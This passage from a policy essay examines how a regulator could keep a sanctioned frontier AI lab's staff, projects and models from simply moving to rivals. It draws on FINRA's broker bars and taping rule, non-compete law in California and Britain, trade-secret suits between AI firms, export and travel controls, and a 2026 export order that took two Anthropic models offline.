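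| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| At the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms were fairly strict, since 48% of advisers left their jobs within a year of misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year, only slightly fewer than the 52% of those who left with no recent misconduct. Egan and colleagues found similar results at firms that had dissolved, where everyone needed a new job. This is the closest parallel to a lab that loses its licence, and it suggests that losing an employer does not by itself make offenders much less likely than their colleagues to find new work in the industry.

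The new jobs were somewhat worse. Compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, advisers with misconduct went to firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less and had about a quarter fewer advisers. More of their new colleagues also had misconduct records, and firms with many such advisers were less likely to dismiss someone for new misconduct. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

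Few of these people were under a bar, since FINRA suspended or barred only about 700 advisers in 2015. Egan and colleagues suggest that firms with many offenders survive because some customers don't know they can check an adviser's record. A frontier lab would have a different reason to overlook misconduct: the recruit knows how to build a better model. The rehiring rate for elite researchers might therefore be well above 44%.

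Leaving discipline to employers also has uneven results. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that after misconduct, women in finance were 9 percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs. Of those who lost their jobs, a third of the women and half of the men found new ones in the industry. The difference remained between men and women in the same role at the same firm, and the women's misconduct was, if anything, less costly. A regulator can be biased too, but it usually has to give reasons that someone can challenge.

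### Moving to a register with weaker supervision

A bar's reach also depends on how the regulator defines the industry. In 2008, FINRA barred a broker whom it accused of sending clients false statements to hide their losses. Two years later, the federal commodities regulator fined the same broker $150,000 and banned them from its markets. In 2022, the broker still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida and could sell variable annuities, a retirement product whose value depends on investments (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2024, *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*). Neither bar covered insurance sales, which state regulators supervise.

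Many others made a similar move without being barred. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, traced 395,887 people who left FINRA's register between 2010 and 2020. About a third were still on another financial register. Among those who went on selling insurance, 11.9% had serious misconduct on their records, compared with 4.6% of current FINRA brokers. In each later year, 2.6% of the insurance sellers with such a record committed serious misconduct again, compared with 2.0% of the brokers with such a record who stayed under FINRA. The real difference may be larger, because insurance sellers are supervised less closely and their offences are probably caught less often.

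More than 90% of those who left FINRA but stayed in finance already belonged to another register, so they gave up one of their licences and didn't need to apply for a new one.

Tighter rules can push more people to move to another regulator. In 2018 FINRA proposed that firms consult it before hiring "high-risk" brokers, meaning those with a criminal conviction or at least two events such as a settlement of $15,000 or more in the previous five years. About 4,000 brokers met the definition. High-risk brokers who also had an insurance licence then became more likely to leave FINRA's register, while those without one did not. Of the high-risk brokers who left after 2018, 98% had insurance licences in 2022, according to Honigsberg and colleagues. That figure may be too high, because their summary statistics cover only people who were still on some register in 2022. But many clearly kept giving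 financial advice under a less active regulator.

A barred AI researcher would have more places to go than a barred broker. A trading firm or a chip designer might pay almost as well as a lab, so the bar would cost the researcher much less than the $3.5 million in the opening example. That doesn't matter if the purpose is to stop dangerous work, because the researcher would no longer be building frontier models. The serious gaps are foreign labs, where a national bar has no force, and companies that train capable models but fall outside the legal definition of a frontier developer.

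### The taping rule

FINRA has a rule for the situation that worries an AI regulator most, when one firm hires much of an expelled firm's staff. The "taping rule" dates from 1998, and FINRA's *Tape Recording of Registered Persons by Certain Firms* gives its current text. It works as follows:

1. FINRA expels a brokerage for bad sales practices, or the SEC revokes its registration for them. It becomes a "disciplined firm".
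2. Other firms count how many of their registered staff worked there in the past three years. They can leave out anyone who spent 90 days or less at disciplined firms and has no disciplinary history.
3. The rule applies to a firm with 5 to 9 registered staff if at least 40% came from disciplined firms, to one with 10 to 19 if at least four people did, and to one with 20 or more if at least 20% did.
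4. A firm that reaches the threshold for the first time has 30 days to dismiss enough people to fall below it, and can't rehire them for 180 days. It can instead apply for an exemption within the same 30 days, but it can't do both.
5. Otherwise, it has 60 days to begin recording and reviewing all its registered staff's phone calls with customers and potential customers. It must do this for three years and report to FINRA every quarter.

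If a firm with eight registered staff hired three people from an expelled brokerage, it would have 11, so the rule wouldn't apply until it hired a fourth.

The rule makes the new employer supervise everyone more closely, including staff who never worked at the expelled firm. It doesn't forbid anyone to hire these brokers, and FINRA doesn't have to prove that any of them did anything wrong. The extra supervision is expensive enough that firms try to avoid it. NASD's *Notice to Members 05-46* (2005) reports that firms used to wait until about the 60th day to request an exemption, which postponed the recording while NASD, FINRA's predecessor, considered the request. NASD responded by shortening the deadline to 30 days.

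The rule applies to few firms at any time, and FINRA currently lists only two disciplined firms. Penalties can be small. Joseph Stone Capital had to record its calls for three years from September 2021 and agreed to pay $35,000 for recording them inadequately, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Joseph Stone Capital for failing to comply with Taping Rule*. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether recording calls reduces misconduct, so the rule is more useful as a model for writing such a duty than as evidence that one works.

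### A version for frontier labs

If regulators copied the 20% threshold directly, it would rarely apply to a frontier lab. If a regulator closed the imagined lab with 2,500 researchers, and the other nine firms that Zeki Data tracks hired all of them in proportion to each firm's size, the recruits would make up only 12% of each firm's research staff. A single rival with 2,000 researchers could hire 499 of them without reaching the threshold. Yet a team of a few dozen might be enough to restart the dangerous project.

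The regulator could instead count people on each project. If 12 members of the sanctioned team joined a rival's project that already had 30 people, they would make up 29% of it. But the rival could get that share below 20% by moving another 19 of its own employees onto the project, perhaps only on paper. A fixed threshold, such as ten or more people from the sanctioned project working together again, would be harder to evade.

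FINRA's recording rule covers phone calls because that is where dishonest brokers mislead customers. If the sanctioned lab skipped tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the new employer's duty should concern those tests. For three years, the regulator could require the project to keep a log of every training run and safety test that nobody can alter. An outside verifier would check that the cyberattack tests were done before anyone used a new model, even inside the lab. The lab would report to the regulator each quarter.

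The 60-day preparation period lets a brokerage keep selling while it installs its recording system. That would need to change for labs, which should probably not start a large training run with the new team until the log is working.

Suppose this supervision costs $5 million a year for three years. That is $15 million, or $1.25 million for each of the 12 recruits. The cost wouldn't stop a rival willing to pay one researcher $200 million, but it would make a mass offer to ordinary researchers less attractive. If the team moved anyway, the supervision would reduce the harm, because their work would now include the tests that the first lab had skipped.

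### Start-ups that fall below the thresholds

Researchers who join a large rival still work under the legal duties of a frontier developer. If they start a company instead, it may stay below the law's revenue, spending or compute thresholds for years. FINRA's rule has a similar gap because it doesn't apply to firms with fewer than five registered staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the company rather than focus on the size of each model. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was better at coding than many frontier models in 2024 but almost certainly used less compute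 than the proposed threshold. They also point to risks unrelated to any particular model, such as failing to protect a powerful algorithm from theft or to check whether new employees are a security threat.

Counting planned spending would bring some start-ups under the law early. A company whose founders had left a sanctioned lab and raised $2 billion would be covered from its first year, even with no revenue, if it planned to spend $1.2 billion of that on research, but exempt if it planned to spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude small companies to protect new competitors and let officials concentrate on the biggest risks. They also expect the companies at the frontier to change much more slowly than the models. That assumption is reasonable in normal times but least reliable just after a sanction, when the people who matter most may be leaving to start a new company.

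A narrow exception could deal with this without burdening other start-ups. The law could cover any company, whatever its size, that employed ten or more people from a sanctioned project and spent over $50 million a year on training general-purpose models. Only a few companies would meet both conditions. The exception would also need to cover owners, since founders may hold most of the power. FINRA's rule on high-risk brokers does this by requiring a firm to consult FINRA before such a person becomes an owner, manager or broker there.

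The collapse of Cambridge Analytica shows how quickly people can regroup. The consultancy and its British parent, SCL Elections, announced their closure in May 2018, less than two months after the Facebook scandal broke. Senior figures from the group had registered another company, Emerdata, nine months earlier, but it seems never to have become an active consultancy. By June, former Cambridge Analytica employees at an American firm called Data Propria were working for the Republican Party. In July, a former Cambridge Analytica managing director joined Auspex International, a new London consultancy founded by a former Emerdata director.

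Britain did not ban Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, from running companies until October 2020, 29 months after the firm closed. He accepted the seven-year disqualification without admitting wrongdoing. The Insolvency Service, which obtained it, said he had allowed companies he ran to offer potentially unethical services, including stings involving bribery. The disqualification applies in every industry, but he can still work as an ordinary employee, and it doesn't cover any of the firm's analysts. A similar ban would prevent a lab's chief scientist from founding a company but not from doing research at one.

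American regulators acted sooner and focused on conduct. In 2019 Nix and Aleksandr Kogan, whose app had collected the Facebook data, agreed to Federal Trade Commission orders that limit how they can run any future business. A similar order could require a lab's former leader to have every new model independently tested, wherever they worked next. Because the order would apply to them personally, it would still bind them if they founded a start-up that fell below every threshold.

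### Choosing whom to punish

Naming the responsible manager in advance, as Britain does, avoids some of the difficulty of proving who on a large team was to blame. A lab could name one executive for safety testing and another for release decisions, and a regulator could bar either of them for failing to take reasonable steps. The lab might appoint people with little real power as scapegoats, so the appointments should require the regulator's approval, as they do in Britain.

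Barring only managers would leave most of the team free to move, including the researchers whose knowledge a rival wants. Barring the whole team would punish many people without individual evidence against them. A duty on the next employer is fairer to the team, because it lets them keep working and doesn't accuse anyone. Personal bars could then be limited to people who lied, hid results or knowingly broke an order.

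Even for them, a lifetime bar would often be excessive. If compute efficiency improves sixfold each year, someone who returns after a two-year bar knows methods that need 36 times as much compute as the best current ones. That is a heavy penalty, and it makes the researcher much less useful to a rival. A regulator that feared immediate harm could suspend someone at once and hold a hearing within weeks, instead of leaving them at work during several appeals.

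The power to bar individuals would also be easy to abuse. When a lab refuses a government demand, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, officials who could end a researcher's career might threaten the people behind the refusal as well as the company. An independent tribunal should therefore decide each case and publish its reasons, except where they would reveal something dangerous.

Duties based on headcount could also punish people who left a lab because they objected to its conduct. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. If a regulator had closed OpenAI in 2022, a rule copied from FINRA's would have counted them as recruits from a disciplined firm and put Anthropic under special supervision. Such a rule can also lead firms to dismiss the people it counts, since that is the quickest way to avoid it. Honigsberg and colleagues note that some brokerages began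 firing high-risk brokers as FINRA's newer rules approached.

The regulator could use employment records to exclude anyone who left before the breach began. Those who left because of the breach are harder to identify, since anyone could claim that afterwards. People who reported the problem to the authorities would have proof, but a certificate saying so would reveal them as whistleblowers to every future employer. In 2018 British regulators fined Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter. To avoid exposing whistleblowers, the regulator could do the count itself and leave them out without telling either lab.

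## Laws that slow or block a move to a rival

Unlike an industry bar, which requires evidence against a particular person, several laws can keep a researcher from joining a rival without anyone proving misconduct. Some of them already apply to staff at frontier labs. Employers use contracts and trade-secret suits to protect their business, and governments use export and travel controls to protect national security, but none of these were designed to support a sanction against an AI lab.

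A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time. The employee is usually off the payroll during that time, so a six-month clause can mean six months without earning anything from their own profession. Under garden leave, the employee stays on the payroll for a long notice period but may not work for anyone else, and the employer usually keeps them away from the office and from new information. Employers have a reason to use garden leave sparingly because they must pay a salary throughout, whereas an unpaid non-compete costs them almost nothing.

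### California's ban and the failed national one

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in California, where non-competes have been void since 1872. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so a researcher who sells a start-up to a lab can still agree not to compete with the lab.

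The leading case arose from Arthur Andersen's collapse. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in Los Angeles, had signed a contract that barred him from serving his Andersen clients for 18 months after he left. When the firm broke up in 2002, HSBC bought part of its tax practice and offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from the clause only if he gave up any legal claims against it. Edwards refused, so Andersen dismissed him and HSBC withdrew its offer. In 2008 the California Supreme Court held that the clause was void and rejected the argument that courts should enforce narrow restraints.

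Two state laws strengthened the ban in January 2024. SB 699 lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce a void clause, wherever they signed it. AB 1076 made it unlawful to put such a clause in an employment contract and gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell staff who had signed one that it was void. A researcher who signed a non-compete in London and took a job in San Francisco could try to rely on SB 699, but an English court might still order them to comply with the clause.

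In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission voted three to two for a nationwide rule that would have banned almost all new non-competes from September. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside in August, ruling that the commission had no authority to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, after a change of leadership, and has since challenged individual employers instead. State law therefore still decides whether non-competes are enforceable, and a lab that moved its researchers from California to Texas could ask them to sign reasonable ones.

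### Google DeepMind and the promised British reform

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses non-competes. Researchers on projects such as Gemini often have to wait six months before joining a competitor, and senior researchers may have to wait a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spend this time on fully paid garden leave. Google says that it uses non-competes selectively and that its contracts match market standards. A former employee complained that a year is "forever in AI" and that few employers want to sign someone who can't start sooner.

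English courts enforce a non-compete only if the employer can show that it is reasonable. CMS's *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave* explains that the clause should cover only the competing work that the employee does, in the area where the employer does business, for as long as the business needs protection. It adds that a shorter period is more likely to be reasonable in a fast-moving industry. A researcher could therefore argue that a year is too long in AI. DeepMind could reply that a model takes many months to develop, so its plans stay valuable for that long.

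Few employees challenge a non-compete in court, partly because the loser usually pays both sides' costs. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting six months. The paper raises the concern that people obey clauses a court would probably reject. In polling it cites, about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce their non-compete.

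In May 2023 Britain's Conservative government said it would limit non-competes to three months, but it never did. The Labour government's later working paper considered a time limit, a complete ban, and a ban below a salary threshold. The CMA (2026), Britain's competition authority, supports banning non-competes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. Well-paid DeepMind researchers would probably still have non-competes under that approach, but shorter ones.

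On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation to stop non-competes from being "a barrier to hiring for our most promising startups and scaling firms", but gave no scope or timetable (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). If Parliament follows that wording closely, the law might help a researcher join a start-up but not an established rival such as OpenAI. A month earlier, Inherent Labs, an AI start-up whose founders came from DeepMind, had published an open letter from 20 founders calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA).

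Financial companies want the government to keep non-compete clauses but amend the rules on them. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) argues that employers would respond to a ban by using garden leave more. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said the government will also look at long notice periods. But the next Budget gave employers little clarity on these issues, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. DeepMind can therefore still enforce its non-compete clauses if a court finds them reasonable.

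### How much non-competes reduce movement

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the cluster of technology companies around Boston, because California banned non-competes while Massachusetts enforced them. Engineers who changed jobs in California took tacit knowledge with them, which trade-secret suits could not contain, so good ideas spread quickly between companies. Each company lost something when its engineers left but gained from the people it hired. The argument is plausible, but the two regions also differed in culture, industry and military funding, so comparing them can't establish it.

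*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of this argument by comparing how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in large American cities, using monthly survey data from 1994 to 2001. Those in Silicon Valley were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to change employers in any month, a gap equal to roughly 40% of the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved at similar rates, which suggests that state law mattered. But Californians in other industries were no more mobile than people in other states, so California's ban on non-compete agreements seems to increase movement only where employers and staff already have reasons to want it.

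Michigan offers better evidence of cause and effect, because it began to enforce non-competes in 1985 apparently by accident. Legislators replaced the state's antitrust laws and in doing so repealed an old ban on the clauses. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce the clauses, before and after the change. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states, and by roughly twice as much for inventors who specialized in a narrow technical field, as many frontier researchers do.

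Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang et al., 2022) found that the ban increased these workers' mobility by about 11% and new recruits' wages by about 4%. It also found, using job records from 30 states, that technology workers who started a job in a state with average enforcement held about 8% fewer jobs over eight years than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce non-competes.

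These effects are modest. A lab that normally loses 18% of its staff a year would still lose about 16% if it could use non-competes and mobility fell by as much as it rose in Hawaii. But the studies average over many workers who had never signed a non-compete or whose employer wouldn't have enforced it. A lab that expected to lose its best team to a direct competitor would probably go to court, so the effect on that team could be much larger.

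Strict enforcement of non-competes can also push people to leave the state or country. In later work on Michigan, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that inventors became more likely to leave for states that didn't enforce non-competes. Critics fear that DeepMind's non-compete clauses will push researchers abroad, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A British regulator would have even less influence over researchers who moved abroad.

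For a regulator, the delay may matter more than the number of moves. In the earlier example, half of the forbidden work restarted at a rival after six months. The table shows how compulsory leave would change the relocated share if the team still needed six months at the rival to restart the project.

| | No restriction | Six months' leave | Twelve months' leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project restarts after | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
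| Average relocated share in the first year | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average relocated share in the second year | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Six months' leave would give the regulator a full year in which nobody worked on the project at the rival, and the team's methods would be partly out of date by the time the team arrived. The delay would help if the regulator needs time to write a safety rule or test the existing model, but it wouldn't help much if the regulator wants the work to stop for good.

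### Why a regulator can't rely on the lab's contracts

The sanctioned lab decides whether to enforce its own non-competes, and its interests differ from the regulator's. It could waive the clauses for a team that joined a business partner, sell the waivers to a rival along with its technology, or offer them in return for silence. Andersen tried to get Edwards to give up his legal claims in exchange for a waiver when it badly needed to limit its liabilities. A lab in the same position might put similar pressure on the people a regulator most wanted to interview.

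A non-compete may also become unenforceable just when the regulator needs it. Under English law, an employer that dismisses staff in breach of their contracts generally can't hold them to a non-compete. Even a lab that gave proper notice would struggle, after losing its licence, to show that it still had a business to protect.

While the lab stays open, its non-competes protect the owners from some of the punishment. In the earlier example of a run, the founder lost $3 million to the fine and another $100 million because staff left. If non-competes prevented those departures, the founder would lose only the $3 million. The regulator would be more willing to impose the fine, because doing so would no longer risk destroying the lab, but the founder would have much less reason to fear it.

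The non-compete clauses would do more to deter a researcher who expected to move to a rival for higher pay, since the offer is worth less if they have to wait a year for it. But the clauses would also restrict the rest of the team, so staff who had nothing to do with the breach would have to choose between staying at a company in trouble and leaving their field. In *The Firm Strikes Back*, Marx (2011) interviewed 52 inventors and surveyed 1,029 engineers, and found that people with non-competes were more likely to leave their technical field to avoid a lawsuit.

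### Trade secrets and the suits between AI firms

Even in California, a lab can sue to protect its trade secrets. American law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Source code, unpublished training recipes and records of failed experiments can all qualify. An employee may not copy such material for a new employer, and the new employer may not use it if it knows, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly.

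Trade secret law doesn't protect a worker's general skill and experience for the old employer, even if that employer paid for all of it. A researcher who remembers the exact data mixture behind an unreleased model probably knows a trade secret, but the ability to recognise which promising small experiments will fail at full scale is a skill that goes with the researcher to any new job. Many useful memories fall between these two, and a court may not be able to tell which of them influenced a design at the rival.

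Some courts have delayed an employee's move to a rival to protect trade secrets. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a judge can bar someone from a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for about five months. The manager knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks, and Quaker made Gatorade. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also forbids courts to stop someone from taking a job, or to restrict their work merely because of what they know.

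A trade-secret suit needs more than evidence that employees left for a rival. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to steal source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI pointed only to eight former employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Brittain's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reports that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced them to steal secrets or that they used any at OpenAI.

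xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of revealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to OpenAI. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and didn't let xAI amend it again, saying that would be "futile" (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Asking a recruit about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, Konduparty (2026) reports.

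The engineer, Li, was in a much worse position than OpenAI. xAI sued Li separately, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* explains that Li's answers in the civil case could help prosecutors, but if Li stayed silent, xAI could ask the civil court to draw its own conclusions.

An earlier dispute between Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, ended differently because Waymo had evidence of copied files. The engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber bought in 2016. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

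Trade-secret law is much easier to enforce against staff who take files than against rivals who hire people who remember how the work was done. The old employer also decides whether to sue. A sanctioned lab that needed money could settle by licensing its training recipe to the rival, and the dangerous project would then continue there with the lab's permission.

### Why rivals may not agree to leave each other's staff alone

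If every other frontier lab agreed not to hire from a sanctioned lab, its researchers could not move to a frontier rival. American antitrust law treats such an agreement between competing employers as an illegal restraint of trade, unless it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

In the late 2000s, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other Silicon Valley companies secretly agreed not to approach each other's employees. When Steve Jobs complained in 2007 that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, Google fired the recruiter. The Justice Department made six companies abandon these agreements in 2010. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a class action on behalf of about 64,000 employees, about $6,500 per employee before legal fees. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for agreeing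 not to hire from each other.

US antitrust law would probably not excuse an agreement between labs not to hire each other's staff, even if the motive was safety. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous designs. The court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. A court would also have good reason to doubt the labs' motive, because they have a commercial interest in holding down researchers' pay.

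Each lab can still decide independently not to hire someone. If a regulator wants all of them to refuse, it needs a law requiring them to, such as an industry bar. A public order also has the advantage that people can challenge it, which they can't do with a secret agreement they don't know about.

### Export controls that apply to people

US export regulations already restrict what some researchers may work on. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Green-card holders are exempt, but other foreign employees may need a licence before they see the technology.

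Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the licensing process. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach another government. The employer has to keep the person away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Exceptions let employers share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but none covers Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for them.

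Most AI research doesn't involve controlled technology, so these rules rarely affect an ordinary move between labs. They could affect a specialist who tests whether a model can help design weapons. The new employer would need its own licence for that person, which might delay the work even though the move itself was allowed. The government can also extend the controls overnight, as it did in June 2026 with an order that cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from two of its own models.

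Nationality is a poor guide to whose departure would be dangerous. A US citizen who led the forbidden project could start work at a rival the next day, while a junior colleague from China might wait months for a licence. Visa rules can also speed up a move. If a lab closes, a researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and a rival lab is the employer most likely to sponsor them that quickly.

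A different export rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, regardless of any past misconduct. Since October 2022, they have needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain plants in China. The rule covers supplying and servicing equipment, and a wilful breach can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

It had an immediate effect. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that month that Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory chips, had asked American employees in important technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Social media users claimed that every American in the Chinese chip industry had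 resigned overnight, but reporters could confirm far less than that.

Some people kept their jobs and gave up their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American when the rule took effect, but by 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese. The effect of the resignations on Chinese chipmaking is hard to measure, because the same package of rules cut off the supply of American equipment.

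An industry bar has no force at a foreign lab, and this rule could be a model for closing that gap. A law could forbid American researchers to restart a halted project anywhere in the world, with prison for those who did so knowingly. It would work best on people with families, property or future plans in the United States, and would not apply to foreign colleagues who had gone home.

### China's travel controls

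China tries to keep its leading AI researchers from leaving the country. In June 2026, MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) reported that the authorities had extended travel restrictions to people at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The exit and entry administration of the Ministry of Public Security issued the measures, which are understood to apply to founders, elite researchers, top engineers and senior executives, who now need approval to travel abroad.

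A travel control is much harder to avoid than a non-compete, since the employer can't waive it and the employee can't escape it by suing in a friendlier court. But it only stops moves abroad. A researcher at DeepSeek can still take a job at Alibaba, so the control wouldn't prevent a dangerous project from restarting at a Chinese competitor. Its purpose is to protect China's position in the technology race with the United States, which doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba employs the researcher.

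The policy may also discourage people from coming back. Just Security cites an estimate that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Any who return to join a leading Chinese lab risk being unable to leave again. This effect will be hard to detect because nobody counts the researchers who decide not to return.

An American regulator probably couldn't require AI employees to ask permission before travelling abroad. The Supreme Court recognised the freedom to travel abroad as part of constitutional liberty in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The government can still revoke an individual's passport on national-security grounds, but a standing requirement for thousands of employees would be very hard to defend.

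### What it costs to hold people back

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited by Just Security. Some of them would go elsewhere if working at an American lab meant they might lose access to the models or be unable to change employers. A national regulator that stopped a few researchers from moving between two labs it supervises could therefore lose many more to labs outside its authority.

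British labs already compete with Californian ones that can't impose non-competes, so DeepMind has to pay more or offer better work to recruits who notice the difference. Non-competes do have some benefits. The Department for Business and Trade cites a study that found employers provided 14% more training where courts enforced the clauses to an average degree than where courts didn't enforce them. The extra training matters less at a frontier lab, where researchers learn mainly by doing research that the lab needs anyway.

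Restrictions on movement are most harmful when staff want to leave because they think their employer is unsafe. Resigning is often the strongest protest available to them, and it hurts the lab even if the regulator never hears about it. A DeepMind researcher who resigned over a skipped test might have to spend a year away from comparable work, while colleagues who kept quiet went on building the model.

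DeepMind staff have also been fighting a lifelong ban on criticising the company, which they say could silence warnings about AI risks. Google has said it will ease the terms for new recruits, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). British law already voids contract terms that stop workers from making protected disclosures, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to officials to report a suspected breach of the law. But someone who can lawfully report a danger may still be unable to take another job in the field, which may be enough to keep them quiet.

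A regulator could itself order paid leave, which would provide most of the useful delay at a lower cost. There is a precedent in American audit law, which since 2002 has made an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief previously worked on that audit for the firm. The restriction applies to the firm, and no private employer can waive it.

An order halting an AI project could also bar every frontier lab from assigning members of that project's team to similar work for six months. The sanctioned lab would pay their salaries during that time. For 200 people earning $1 million a year, that would cost the lab $100 million, on top of any fine. Overriding California's policy against such restraints would require a federal statute or a new state one. The researchers could still join a university, a safety institute or an unrelated project at a rival.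 Anyone who left before the breach, or reported it, should be exempt.

Such an order would be hard to enforce, since a recruit can informally advise colleagues on the forbidden project. It would also do little against a start-up that the regulator didn't know about. Because six months is short, most researchers would probably wait at home on full pay, though some might use the time to plan their own company.

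## Orders against models, weights and computing power

A researcher who resigns from a lab can start work at a rival the next week, but the model they helped to build stays with the lab, along with its weights and the data centre. If a regulator orders the lab to switch that model off, it stays off even if the people who built it leave, and a rival can't turn it back on by hiring them.

An order against a firm tends to raise r, the relocated share, because it sends trained people onto the job market, whereas an order against a model leaves them in their jobs. For that model, r starts close to zero and rises only as someone else builds an equivalent. By the earlier estimate, that might take an established rival three to nine months if it hired the team. The collateral cost may also be lower, because the lab can keep selling its other models. But the order doesn't cover the lab's next model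 or a similar one that a competitor already sells.

### How two models went offline in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give either model to anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed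 available.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff and approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but left Fable 5 restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to consult the government about adding more.

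### What the two sides disputed

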